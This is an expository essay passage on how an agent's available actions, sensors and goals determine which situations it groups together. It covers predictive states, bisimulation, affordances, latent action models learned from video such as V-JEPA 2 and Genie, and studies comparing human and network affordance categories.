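If the room never moves, the network can learn the sensor readings at each position without learning that two steps in different places are equally long. If the room moves between steps, the same part of it is sometimes to the left of the arm and sometimes to the right, so representing equal steps in the same way becomes useful. Laflaquière (2020), in *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration*, found the same pattern with an arm that carried a 16-by-16-pixel camera and whose base jumped around ten rooms.

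Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz think these results cast doubt on purely passive approaches to learning about space, and they note that an agent with access only to its sensory input could not have produced them. But their own network was also passive, in the sense that it chose none of its movements. A program picked the arm positions at random and stored three million steps, and the network learned from these. It needed a record of the joint positions but did not need to control them. Similarly, the tray agent scanned every position on a fixed grid and had no control over its jumps. Another agent with the same body could calculate the same functions from a log of the tray agent's positions and light readings.

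A log of the light readings alone would be much less useful. Laflaquière and colleagues show this with two light sensors that slide along a line. Plotting one sensor's readings against the other's gives a curve, but the same movement in another scene gives a completely different curve, and neither curve shows that the movement was the same. A formal proof also shows that still images don't determine the effects of actions. Terekhov and O'Regan accept, however, that an agent that already knows there is space may be able to reconstruct it without acting. Video models have part of this advantage because their engineers preserve the layout of each picture and the order of the frames.

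### From the tray to a real body

These agents' worlds are built to suit the method. Their sensors give exactly the same reading whenever they return to the same place in an unchanged scene, which a real camera never quite does. The scene also has to stay still during each scan and vary enough that different places can be told apart. In a room with only vertical stripes, moving up or down would not change the light readings, so the agent could learn nothing about movement in that direction. Terekhov and O'Regan compare this with kittens raised among vertical stripes, which experimenters reported were blind to the movement of horizontal objects.

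Real surroundings also contain many things that move separately. If a cup slides across a table, following it with the eye restores the view of the cup but shifts the view of the table, so no eye movement compensates for the whole change. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest looking in one part of the input at a time for changes that movement can compensate for, but their simulations contain only one rigid object.

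Terekhov and O'Regan go further and argue that physical space might not exist, since an agent could form the idea of it from regularities in its readings alone. The sound agent supports the point that an agent could form the idea this way, because pitch can have the required regularities. But it gives no reason to doubt that space exists. In the main simulation, the regularities existed because the programmers had calculated every light reading from distances in an ordinary plane.

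The method would also need changes to work for an animal or robot that walks. A given setting of the tray agent's muscles always puts the retina in the same place within the body, so a given position reading always corresponds to that place. Walking repeats the same leg movements, so the legs may be in the same position after ten steps as after one, even though the body has moved farther.

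## How available actions decide which situations count as the same

The tray agent's idea of space depended on which ways it could move its retina. Something similar is true of any body in any surroundings, and probability theory can describe it without geometry. A system's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. No two long histories are quite alike, so a predictor that treated each one as a new situation could never use what it had learned. It has to treat some histories as the same, and which ones it can safely merge depends on whether it only watches or also acts.

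### Two definitions of a situation

For a predictor that only watches, two histories h and h′ are the same if every sequence of future observations is equally probable after both. With π for the recording policy, as before, the condition is

p(o₁ … oₙ | h, π) = p(o₁ … oₙ | h′, π)

for every length n and every sequence of observations o₁ … oₙ. *Computational Mechanics*, a paper on finding the patterns in random processes, defines *causal states* as groups of histories that agree in this way. One can find them by first grouping histories that agree about the very next observation, and then splitting any group whose members disagree about longer futures. Despite the name, two histories can share a causal state even though some action that the recorder never took would have very different effects after each.

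For an agent with a set of actions A, two histories are the same if the probabilities agree whatever the agent does next:

p(o₁ … oₙ | h, a₁ … aₙ) = p(o₁ … oₙ | h′, a₁ … aₙ)

for every sequence of observations and every sequence of actions a₁ … aₙ from A. Each probability is for what would follow if the agent performed those actions. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends causal states to systems with inputs in this way. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove that no model that predicts from the past alone can manage with fewer states than these groups.

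Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, present the same idea as an infinite table. Each row is a history, and each column is a test, meaning a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow, such as "push, and the door opens". Each entry is the probability of those observations if the agent performs those actions after that history. Two histories are the same situation when their rows are identical. A *predictive state representation* describes the present by the predictions for a few well-chosen tests, from which the predictions for all other tests follow. It needs no hidden facts, so "locked" would only be shorthand for a set of predictions about pushing, turning keys and so on.

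### Four doors

Suppose a corridor has what look like four identical doors. One is an unlocked wooden door, one is a locked wooden door, one is a picture of a door painted on a brick wall, and one is an unlocked steel door. All four are flush with the wall, so a camera sliding past on rails gets the same view of each. Three other bodies have no camera, and each can do only one thing.

| Body and action | Unlocked wood | Locked wood | Painted on brick | Unlocked steel | Groups |
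|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on rails: slide past | door in view | door in view | door in view | door in view | 1 |
| Hand: push | opens | stays shut | stays shut | opens | 2 |
| Drill: bore beside the handle | wood shavings | wood shavings | brick dust | bit skids | 3 |
| Magnet: touch | falls away | falls away | falls away | sticks | 2 |

The unlocked wooden door belongs with the steel one if we group doors by what a hand can do to them, and with the locked one if we group them by what a drill can do. The drill grouping makes more distinctions, but neither grouping is a finer version of the other.

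For a fixed set of histories, giving the same body more actions can split groups but can't merge them. A hand with a magnet has three groups, because it can now tell the steel door from the unlocked wooden one. A hand with a drill can tell all four apart. If a sequence of actions already distinguishes two histories, they stay distinct when actions are added, because that sequence is still available. In Singh and colleagues' table, new actions add columns, which can add differences between rows but can't remove any.

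A new action combined with an old one can also distinguish situations that neither distinguishes alone. Suppose the drill couldn't sense what it was boring into. A body with only the drill would then put every situation in one group, and a body with only a hand can't tell the locked door from the painted one. But if drilling beside the handle frees the bolt, a body with both could drill and then push, and only the locked door would open.

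The rule applies to situations grouped by their predicted futures, but actions can also group situations in other ways. The simulated agent that could not rotate its retina grouped changes by whether it could undo them. Adding a motor to rotate the retina would have led it to group a tilted picture with an upright one.

Two bodies with the same sensor and the same reachable places can still differ in which situations count as the same for them. Weinstein and colleagues (2022) describe a row of five squares in which the two end squares smell bad. One robot can step left or right, and another can step forward or turn round. Each senses only whether its own square smells. To predict what it will smell after any series of moves, the sidestepping robot must track which square it is on, regardless of which way it faces. The turning robot must track how many squares lie ahead of it, regardless of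 which end it is facing.

Each robot therefore has five categories, but the two robots group situations differently. Facing the left end from one square away and facing the right end from one square away are the same situation for the turning robot, but different situations for the sidestepping robot. An observer watching the two robots move along the row might not notice any important difference between them.

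Actions can split a category only if the sensors register a difference afterwards. Weinstein and colleagues also consider a sensorless robot in a grid of four squares. It can't tell the grid from an endlessly branching world in which it never returns to the same place, and giving it more ways to move would not help. But *An Internal Model Principle for Robots* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions, a sensor that singles out just one place is enough for a robot to tell every place apart by where its actions lead. If only the left end of the row smelled, the sidestepping robot could identify each square by the number of steps to the smell.

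### Rewards and renamed actions

Engineers who train agents by reward often start from states rather than histories. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) defines *bisimulation* as a way of grouping states so that two states belong together if, for every action, both give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

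The definition of the groups refers to the groups themselves, so one finds them by repeated splitting. The procedure first groups states in which each action earns the same reward, then separates any two from which the same action leads into different groups, and repeats this separation until no group splits further. Rosas and colleagues connect this to the earlier definition, which groups histories by their predicted futures. If the states are whole histories and one compares observations instead of rewards, the coarsest bisimulation is exactly that grouping.

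If states must match exactly to count as the same, a door that opens on 99% of pushes and one that opens on 98% fall into different groups, even if the difference hardly matters. Engineers therefore often use a bisimulation metric, which measures the distance between any two states by how much their rewards and next states differ.

Bisimulation also compares each action only with the action of the same name. A person pushes a door from one side and pulls it from the other, so bisimulation separates the two sides even though both offer a way through. An *MDP homomorphism* lets the matching of actions depend on the state, so "push" on one side can correspond to "pull" on the other. Rosas gives the example of walking, where advancing the free leg means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses the mirror symmetry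 of a standard control problem, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep the pole on top of it upright. Pushing left when the pole leans left is equivalent to pushing right when it leans right.

This limits how much an unusual body can change a system's categories. Systems using the two camera mounts that needed 100 and 40 motor steps for the same turn would group situations identically, since each command for one mount has a counterpart for the other. Wheels that do only what a pair of legs can do would also leave the grouping unchanged. A new effector changes the grouping only if some of its actions have effects that the old actions could not produce.

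### How goals merge groups

An agent with a hand and a magnet can distinguish three kinds of door, but it may not need to. If it is rewarded only for getting through, the steel door and the unlocked wooden one count as the same, because a push opens both and using the magnet brings no reward on either. The locked and painted doors form the other group. If the agent is instead rewarded for finding somewhere to hang a notice with the magnet, the steel door forms one group and the other three doors form another. The grouping changes with the reward even though the agent's body and sensors stay the same.

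Suppose an agent has a hand and a drill and is rewarded for getting through doors. The doors then fall into three groups. The agent can immediately push open the unlocked wooden door and the steel door, it has to drill the locked door first, and it can't open the painted door. If the reward depends only on whether the agent ever gets through, and not on how long it takes, the first two groups merge.

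Weinstein and colleagues give a procedure for grouping situations using both the agent's goals and its actions. It starts from a division based on a goal, such as danger and safety, and splits it only until the current category and the chosen action determine the next category. If every action has a definite result, there is exactly one coarsest grouping of this kind.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result about models of the world instead of situations. They treat two models as equivalent if a planner's calculations give the same results with either. As the calculations cover more policies and more ways of valuing outcomes, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect model is left. A planner that needs only a few policies and ways of valuing outcomes can therefore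 use a model that is wrong in many respects.

Affordances fit into this scheme as groupings relative to an outcome. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, attach to each action an *intent*, which is the result the action is supposed to have. Write I for the intended probabilities of the next states, P for the actual ones and d for half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The action is afforded in a state if

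d(I, P) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of failure one is prepared to accept. Suppose the intent of pushing is to end up on the other side, and a stiff door opens on nine pushes out of ten. Then d is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the door affords passage if ε is 0.1 or more.

On this definition, an affordance is a pairing of a state with an action. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid, where moving left is afforded in every square except those with a wall on the left. They keep intent separate from reward. Like Gibson's letterbox, a coffee machine keeps its affordance even for someone with no use for it, such as a person about to go to bed.

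Khetarpal and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which moves would succeed in a simulated room divided by a wall. The training data came from random moves, so the network was passively trained in the sense used here, but the data included a record of every move. A second network learned to predict where each move would lead, using only moves that the first network predicted were likely to succeed. For a move away from the wall that was longer than any in training, all five versions of this second network made reasonable predictions, compared with one of five versions trained on all the moves. When the long move went into the wall, the versions trained on all the moves predicted that the agent would pass through it, while the first network predicted that the move would fail.

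This gives some support to the idea that a learner can acquire affordances from a log of someone else's actions. But the engineers chose the intents, which here were movements in four directions. We can use the definition to identify which doors afford passage once somebody has decided that passage matters, but it doesn't explain how a system would come to care about passage.

### Red, green and blue

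All these definitions take the effects of actions as given. In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) asked how much a learner could find out about these effects from still images. They proved that, for reversible changes such as moving a step to the right or changing colour, any collection of unordered still images could have come from several worlds in which the same actions have different effects.

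In their example, an agent can be red, green or blue. If pressing a button changes the colour, repeated presses could cycle it from red to green to blue in one world and from red to blue to green in another. Photographs of the agent in each colour fit both worlds equally well, so taking more of them would not help tell the worlds apart.

The theorem's formula for the minimum number of alternative worlds gives five for a single cycle of three colours, which is too many. Three colours can be listed in six orders, but a cycle is the same wherever it starts, so the six orders describe only two different cycles, the actual one and one alternative. The argument still holds, because one alternative is enough to show that the images don't determine what the button does.

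The paper's title is also stronger than its proof. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "interaction" to mean that the training data should consist of transitions, each containing an observation, an action and the next observation. The proof does not depend on who chose the action. They trained their networks on 15,000 stored transitions from a simulated disc that moved around a square and reappeared on the opposite side whenever it crossed an edge. A network trained only on still images learned two numbers that closely matched the disc's position, but it did not learn how the four possible movements would change those numbers. A second network learned this from the transitions, including the jump from one edge to the other.

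A network could learn the disc's position from still images, because similar images often come from neighbouring positions. A network that relies on this will often be right. The theorem shows only that the images can't guarantee a correct answer.

Video adds the order of events. If there is one button and somebody presses it before every frame, the video shows which cycle is the real one. Suppose instead that there are two buttons, "forward" and "back", which move the colour one step through the cycle in opposite directions. The recorder chooses between them at random before each frame, and in the video green follows red 80% of the time and blue follows red the other 20%. The video would have exactly the same statistics whether the forward button turns red to green and the recorder pressed it 80% of the time, or it turns red to blue and the recorder pressed it 20% of the time.

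The two possibilities differ only in the names of the buttons, so a model that learned the video perfectly would have the same categories in either case. A single labelled press would settle which was right. A third possibility is that there is just one button, which moves the colour one way 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time, whatever anyone wants. This would produce the same video, but the difference is more than a name, because an agent can choose the next colour only with two reliable buttons. Methods that infer actions from video have to work with sequences like these, which show what changed and how often but not whether anyone could have controlled it.

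### When watching gives finer categories

Singh and colleagues treat a system that nobody controls as one with a single available action. Adding actions can only split groups of situations, so it might seem that an agent with many actions always makes every distinction a passive predictor makes, and more.

An agent's grouping of situations would preserve every distinction in a passive predictor's grouping if the agent kept the predictor's one action, but usually it doesn't. That action amounts to letting the recorder carry on. A robot that replaces the recorder gains its own actions but loses that one, so neither grouping has to preserve all the distinctions in the other.

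For example, a guard wearing a head camera might try every door on the way out and none on the way back. For a robot that takes the guard's place, standing in front of a given door is the same situation on both trips, because the door would respond to a push in the same way. A model trained to predict the guard's video has to distinguish the two trips, because the guard's hand will reach for the door on only one of them.

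The recording policy can also hide differences. Suppose one door opens only when pushed and another only when pulled, and a sensor on each frame records just "open" or "shut". If visitors push half the time and pull half the time, both doors open on half of all attempts:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1

A passive predictor has no reason to separate the two doors, but a robot that has to choose between pushing and pulling does.

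Sensors can also make categories finer. If somebody painted the four doors different colours, a model predicting the camera's pictures would need four groups, while a hand without a camera would still need two. A video model can similarly separate kinds of cloud that no effector could affect. Rosas and colleagues note that an engineer building a simulated world to test a robot can leave out everything that makes no difference to what the robot can do or sense, including the quantum physics of its surroundings. The maker of a video model can't discard detail on this basis. V-JEPA 2 may discard some detail too, but nothing in its video training makes it discard the detail that is irrelevant to a hand.

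Visible differences can even lead a passive model to the categories a person would learn by acting. A model trained on photographs of a building might group doors by how worn their handles are. Because people wear down the handles of the doors they use, this grouping could match the division into locked and unlocked almost perfectly. The match might last until somebody locked a door with a worn handle or fitted a new handle to an unlocked one. To find out which grouping the model had learned, an experimenter would need pictures of both cases and would have to know from another source which doors open.

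The definitions also permit finer categories. They give the coarsest grouping that still allows perfect prediction, so they determine which differences a perfect predictor must keep. A trained network predicts imperfectly, and it may also keep differences that don't affect its predictions. If two doors look different in its input, its internal representations may retain some trace of that difference even if no body or recorder ever treated the doors differently.

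## Learning about action from recordings alone

Several cognitive scientists think that a model needs to act on the world to understand it, so recordings alone are not enough. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) describe both brains and generative AI as models that predict input. But an animal's model serves to keep the animal alive, so it has to capture how the animal's own actions change what it senses. The animal can also test its best guesses by intervening in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that genuine understanding depends on this kind of interaction, and that passive models lack it.

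Rafiee and Sutton argue for *enactive* AI, in which perceiving is something an agent does. The agent would learn from continual experience instead of a fixed dataset, its perception and action would develop together, and its body would shape which similarities matter to it. It would also have autonomy, meaning that its standards of success would come from its own need to keep itself going. Rafiee and Sutton find autonomy missing almost everywhere. A control system such as a thermostat tracks its distance from a target, but somebody else sets the target. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, comes closer because the agent can judge a whole course of action by its results, but engineers still choose the reward.

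Some of this can be tested. If passive models can't capture the consequences of action, they should be unable to infer from video what actions are possible, or to plan with them. It is harder to say whether a system that can do these things understands anything. Rafiee and Sutton accept that they have not turned the enactive ideas into measurements. They ask what test could distinguish skilful engagement from reproducing patterns, and whether a software agent with tools counts as having a body.

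### A small code for what changed

A *latent action model* is meant to recover the missing actions from the video. It consists of two networks. The inverse model receives two consecutive frames and outputs a short code. The forward model receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, and nobody specifies what the code should mean.

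The inverse model could copy the whole second frame into the code instead of encoding what changed, so engineers keep the code small. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, takes 98,304 bits to store. A code with eight possible values carries only 3 bits, which is far too little to copy the frame but enough to distinguish eight kinds of change. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, reasoned that where nothing happens by chance, the player's action is a very compact description of the change between two frames.

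They tested their method, called LAPO, on recordings of skilled play in 16 video games, without the button presses. In a game called Miner, the codes fell into clusters that closely matched the player's real moves. A second network then learned to imitate the experts in terms of these codes. About 200 labelled moves were enough to match the codes to buttons so that the system could play the games. It then played better than a standard reinforcement learning program trained for four million steps.

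Codes and a few labels would also be enough for the forward and back buttons described earlier. But a latent action model would use the same two codes for a single unreliable button, because it is trained to describe the change well, whether or not anyone could have chosen it. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a version of LAPO recovers suitable action codes from video, but only under certain conditions.

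*Genie* (2024) describes a model that learned from video alone to generate worlds a person can control. It produced about one frame per second and had a memory of 16 frames. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) reports that a later version, Genie 3, generates worlds from text at 24 frames per second and keeps them coherent for minutes.

Models still work better when trained with recorded actions than with actions inferred from video. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) compares two Genie-type models that differ only in this respect, both trained on a platform game played at random. The inferred codes matched all seven of the game's actions, but the model that received the true actions produced better pictures and was easier to control.

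### When other things move

A game screen suits this method because the player causes many of the changes on it. In ordinary video, leaves blow, other people walk past and the camera shakes. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) points out that training a model only to reconstruct the next frame doesn't specify which of these changes the code should include.

Suppose the code can hold only one number. A robot arm's movements account for 1 unit of change in the picture, measured as squared error, and the camera's unrelated shaking accounts for 9. The forward model is left with an error of 9 if the number describes the arm's movements, but only 1 if it describes the shaking. Training will therefore favour the shaking, even though the engineers wanted the code to describe the arm.

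Limiting the size of the code does not keep the background out either. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove this for a simplified case in which both networks are linear. Write o for the first frame, o′ for the second, q for the change the action causes and ε for the change from everything else:

o′ = o + q + ε

The forward model already has o, but ε depends on the new background, which appears only in o′. Information about that background can therefore reach the forward model only through the code. If the background varies enough, every code that minimises the error contains some of this information.

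Lee and colleagues found the same leak in LAPA, a latent action model for robots. Its code for a movement also described what the robot looked like. They gave the inverse model a first frame with the original robot and a second frame in which a simulated robot of another type had replaced it and made the same movement. If the code had contained only the movement, the forward model would have drawn the original robot after its move. Instead, it drew something close to the substitute. On a standard measure of picture quality, its output scored 7.3 decibels worse than usual when compared with the original robot, but only 1.9 decibels worse when compared with the substitute.

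One remedy is to compute the codes from the output of an image network that responds less to the background. Engineers can also film from several angles or add some real action labels. *LAFP* (2026) notes that labels for around 10% of the data can greatly improve how well a system later imitates what it has seen. Labels help because they identify which changes count as actions, information the video alone does not provide.

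The codes learned from head-mounted cameras tend to describe the camera's motion. Lee and colleagues treat this as noise because they want to know what the hands did. For O'Regan and Noë, however, seeing depends on movements such as turning the head, so a code for camera motion would capture part of what they mean by a sensorimotor contingency. Some engineers also want a code for camera motion. *Action Forcing* (2026) describes a method that follows points through unlabelled video, extracts the main patterns in their motion and turns these into controls for moving the camera through a generated scene.

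Ordinary video also shows many different bodies. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models on a large collection of YouTube videos (*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, 2026). When they restricted a model to a fixed set of codes, its prediction of a man walking into a room looked more like a blob. Codes made of 128 numbers captured the man. To limit how much information these codes carried, they used either noise or a penalty on large values.

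To find out what these codes meant, Garrido and colleagues applied codes from one video to another. The code for a man moving left made a flying ball stop and move left. When they applied a walking person's code to a shot of two people, only the person closest to where the walker had been in the frame began to move. The videos had no body in common, so the model had learned to represent changes at particular places in the camera's view.

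No body, human or otherwise, can make whatever is at one spot in its view slide to the left, so this way of grouping changes doesn't match any body's actions. The grouping comes from the frame of the picture, so it is odd but not clearly a body-foreign category.

Garrido and colleagues also checked for leaks by splicing unrelated clips together. The prediction error at least doubled at the cuts, so the codes could not have contained much of the new scene. This seems to conflict with the result for LAPA, but the two tests differ in what the models predict and in how much the codes would have to hold. Garrido and colleagues' model predicts the summaries from V-JEPA 2's encoder, while LAPA predicts pixels, and a whole new scene is much harder to fit into a code than a change of robot.

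Newer methods change where the code comes from or what it has to predict. *DreamX* (2026) describes reading the codes from the internal representations of a model already trained to generate video. *ReLAP* (2026) trains codes in sequences, so that each code must stay useful when the model predicts from its own imperfect earlier predictions instead of real frames.

### From video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 was trained in stages, so what it learned before receiving any recorded actions can be tested separately. Assran and colleagues tested the video stage by training small classifiers on the frozen encoder's output. The classifiers correctly identified 77.3% of actions in a test that depends on recognising motion. In kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view, the action that would begin one second later was among the top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action,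 compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. The model therefore contained a good deal of information about what people do and are likely to do next before it had any data on commands.

The system could steer an arm only after the robot training, and engineers specified the goal with a picture. The system samples many possible sequences of movements, predicts the summary of the view each would produce, and looks for the sequence whose predicted summary is closest to that of the goal picture. The arm makes the first movement in that sequence, and the system plans again.

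In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) revised the video training so that the model also had to predict summaries for the visible patches, and they used far more still images. They report a 20% improvement in the robot's grasping success, which they credit to better spatial detail in the encoder's output. Better passive training can therefore improve robot control.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept the improved encoder frozen and used over a hundred times as much robot data, from 12 kinds of robot. The table compares the original V-JEPA 2 system with their largest model.

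| Task | V-JEPA 2, under 62 hours with actions | RoboJEPA, 6,692 hours with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | cup 65%, box 25% | 67% |
| Lift | not tested | 50% |
| Pick and place | cup 80%, box 65% | 27% |

In pick and place, V-JEPA 2 received pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal, while RoboJEPA received only the goal, so the lower figure does not show that more data made the system worse. The V-JEPA 2 figures also come from only ten trials per task in each of two laboratories. For comparison, Octo, a system trained to imitate more than a million robot demonstrations, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and never grasped the box.

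Zholus and colleagues also trained smaller models and found that abilities appeared in a regular order in simulated kitchens. Models could move the arm to a given position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training. Moving it while holding an object took about three times as many operations, getting round an obstacle took ten times as many, and pushing an object toward a target took a hundred times as many. All these models used the same passively trained encoder. Whatever the encoder had learned from watching people push things, the models still needed a lot of training on robot data before they could use the arm to push an object to a target. Pushing may have taken more training partly because it requires planning several steps ahead.

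Garrido and colleagues' experiment shows more clearly how much of such a skill can come from video, because their forward model learned only from YouTube videos. They then trained a small controller network on robot recordings to translate a robot's commands into the model's codes. When moving an arm to a goal position, the combined system planned about as well as V-JEPA 2 did after its robot training. In the earlier formula S = g(f(M), E), where f maps motor commands to positions and g maps positions and surroundings to sensory input, the system learned most of g from video and f from the robot recordings. This evidence covers moving the arm but not handling objects.

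The controller worked only if it also received the camera's view, because the same command can move the arm to the left or right of the picture, depending on where the camera stands. When the controller received the command alone, it learned to output a code that produced no movement, probably because this was the average of opposite answers. V-JEPA 2 has a similar weakness, since it must infer the direction of the arm's commands from the picture and can't do so reliably if the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. In one example that called for a movement of about 10 cm, the movement the model rated best was in the correct direction but only about half as long.

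These results are evidence against the idea that passive models can't capture the consequences of action, and weaker evidence against the claim about testing. The robot checks its position after every movement, but the networks stay fixed, so a wrong prediction leads to a new plan without improving the model. Rafiee and Sutton would also point out that people supply the picture of the goal.

Information about actions may also affect what a model recognises, as the sensorimotor theory predicts. Scherr, Guo and Moraitis (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies*, treated the cropping and flipping of a photograph as if they were a viewer's movements. They trained networks to identify the transformation between two versions of a picture, as well as the usual task of judging whether both came from the same picture. Accuracy on a test with 100 categories rose from 65.3% to 66.6%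 for a small network and from 70.8% to 71.9% for a larger one. The effect is small, and it required information about the "movements" but not control over them, since a program chose them.

### Records of experiments

In 2023, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* tested whether a network could learn to experiment from recordings alone. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind built systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed each round. A programmed expert set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained the network only to imitate records of the expert's moves.

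D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly. In the tests, the strongest influences on E ran through D. The network discovered this by experimenting and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value. Observing without intervening during the test was not enough. In another version with ten variables, the network learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, even when it had never seen those five together.

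Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model, trained only to predict text, on a related task in words. After four worked examples, the model could apply the strategy to a new case, provided the examples included explanations or reasoning. The model is old by current standards, but the experiment is still informative because many later language models also learned by interaction and reward, which makes it harder to tell what passive training contributed to them.

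The strategy was learnable because the records contained interventions. Suppose a film shows a kettle whose light comes on whenever the water heats. The light might cause the heating, or the switch might cause both. If someone in the film removes the bulb and the water still boils, any viewer can rule out the first explanation. Lampinen and colleagues note that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental when somebody else reads them. They also cite work in which a network inferred causes from data in which the interventions were not labeled. Films of people contain many interventions, while a film of clouds contains almost none.

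The expert also set each variable regardless of its current value, whereas people usually act for reasons that a film may not show. Suppose half the doors in a building are locked, and the staff know which ones and push only the unlocked doors. Every push in a film of the staff opens a door, so a model trained on the film would expect every push to work, but a robot that pushed doors at random would get through only half of them. Film of a visitor who tried every door would be better training data. Recovering the actions does not solve this problem, because even a perfect list of the staff's pushes would be just as misleading. Lee and colleagues avoid it in their proofs by assuming that the recorded agent's choices don't depend on the background.

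### The recorder's repertoire

An action that the recorder never takes has zero weight in the formula for predicting video, so a model learns nothing about the action's effects from that term. Film of people pushing the four doors from the earlier example could give a latent action model a code for "opens" and one for "stays shut", but it could not show that a magnet sticks to one of the doors.

A model can generalize somewhat beyond its training data. Garrido and colleagues' model applied a man's movement to a ball, and Lampinen and colleagues' network used a causal link that was absent from its training. But both models built on kinds of action that were in their training data. These results give no reason to think a model could learn what a drill does to a door from film in which nobody drills.

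Most video is recorded by people and reflects the ways people move and act. Most of V-JEPA 2's video came from YouTube, including many videos of people demonstrating how to do things. People's habits can also limit recordings made by machines. A drone can fly sideways or backwards, but *Action Forcing* notes that forward motion dominates real footage from both walkers and drones. It mentions a project that replaced such footage with scenes from a game engine for this reason. A model trained on the real drone footage would learn much more about flying forward than about the other ways a drone can move.

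The same limit applies when engineers add robots. *GeoLAM* (2026) describes a system that derives its action codes entirely from videos of people, then uses them as targets when it learns to control a robot. Recordings of robots contain real commands for non-human effectors, but people steered the arms in much of this data, including all of V-JEPA 2's robot data. A two-finger gripper can do things no hand can, such as turn without limit if its wrist allows it, but a model will learn this from recordings only if an operator or a control program made the robot do it.

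## How closely models trained on human data match human action categories

If a model learns from photographs, video and text that people made, its action-relative categories should tend to resemble human ones. Researchers have tested this by asking people how places, objects and words relate to action, and comparing their answers with a model's answers or internal representations.

### Six ways of moving through a place

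Bartnik and Groen (2023), in *Humans and CNNs see differently*, collected 231 Flickr photographs of everyday indoor and outdoor places, all taken from eye level and without people, animals or prominent objects. About 22 people labelled each photograph for each of five properties: objects, materials, scene type, overall character, and whether one could walk, cycle, drive, swim, boat or climb there. Labels for swimming and boating tended to occur together, as did those for cycling and driving, while climbing varied separately.

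Bartnik and Groen compared these labels with activity in brains and networks using *representational similarity analysis*. For every pair of photographs, the method measures how much people's labels differ and how much the activity in a brain region or network differs. If the two sets of differences correlate, photographs with similar labels also tend to produce similar activity.

By this measure, the action labels correlated only about 0.3 on average with the other four sets of labels, which correlated 0.61 with one another. What a place contains and what it is made of therefore poorly predict how people think they could move through it. Twelve people then looked at 90 of the photographs in a brain scanner. Of all the labels, the action labels best matched activity in all three regions of the visual cortex that respond strongly to scenes, but they were the worst match for activity in three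 networks trained to name types of scene.

The full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik and colleagues, 2025), added networks trained to recognise objects and to do a range of other visual tasks. These networks also matched how people group places by objects better than how people group them by actions. Training networks on the action labels brought them closer to people, as did using a language model's numerical representations of action words, but no network matched people fully.

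Bartnik and colleagues also found that the brain's grouping by action did not depend on whether people in the scanner were thinking about actions, thinking about objects or doing an unrelated task. This finding may be less secure than the others, because an earlier conference abstract from the same project was titled *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues, 2024).

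The follow-up *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025) measured the timing of brain responses with electrodes on the scalp. It reports that within 200 milliseconds, the brain's response distinguishes places by the actions they allow, separately from their objects and simple visual features. The networks matched the earliest responses well, mainly because both reflected simple features, but matched the action-related responses poorly.

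In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen attributes the difference to people's experience of the physical world, which a model inside a computer lacks. The study can't establish this because it tested no models with bodies. Networks also agreed more with people when they received action labels, which are other people's answers and give a network no experience of moving. Many of the people who judged that a lake could be crossed by boat have presumably never steered one.

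### A model that has the category and scores zero

A low correlation doesn't show that a network lacks a category. Suppose a model gives each place two numbers. The first is 3 indoors and 0 outdoors, and the second is 1 if people can swim there and 0 if they can walk there. The model's difference between two places is the sum of the differences in the two numbers.

| Pair of places | Difference by what people can do | Difference in the model |
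|---|---|---|
| Lake and indoor pool | 0 | 3 |
| Footpath and corridor | 0 | 3 |
| Lake and footpath | 1 | 1 |
| Indoor pool and corridor | 1 | 1 |
| Lake and corridor | 1 | 4 |
| Indoor pool and footpath | 1 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the two columns, the kind Bartnik and Groen used, is exactly 0, even though the model's second number perfectly separates swimming places from walking places. The correlation doesn't reflect this separation because the difference between indoors and outdoors is three times as large.

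There are at least four explanations for a mismatch between a model and people:

- The category is missing, so nothing in the model separates the situations that people separate.
- The category is unused. The model has it but does not draw on it in the task at hand.
- The probe is poor, so the experimenter's measurement fails to pick up a category that the model has and may well use.
- The model has a rival category and groups the same situations by something else.

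A model's category could reflect a body unlike a human's only if it differed from the human action category, and most categories that differ would not reflect such a body. For example, the model in the table sorts places mainly by whether they are indoors, which does not depend on what any particular body can do.

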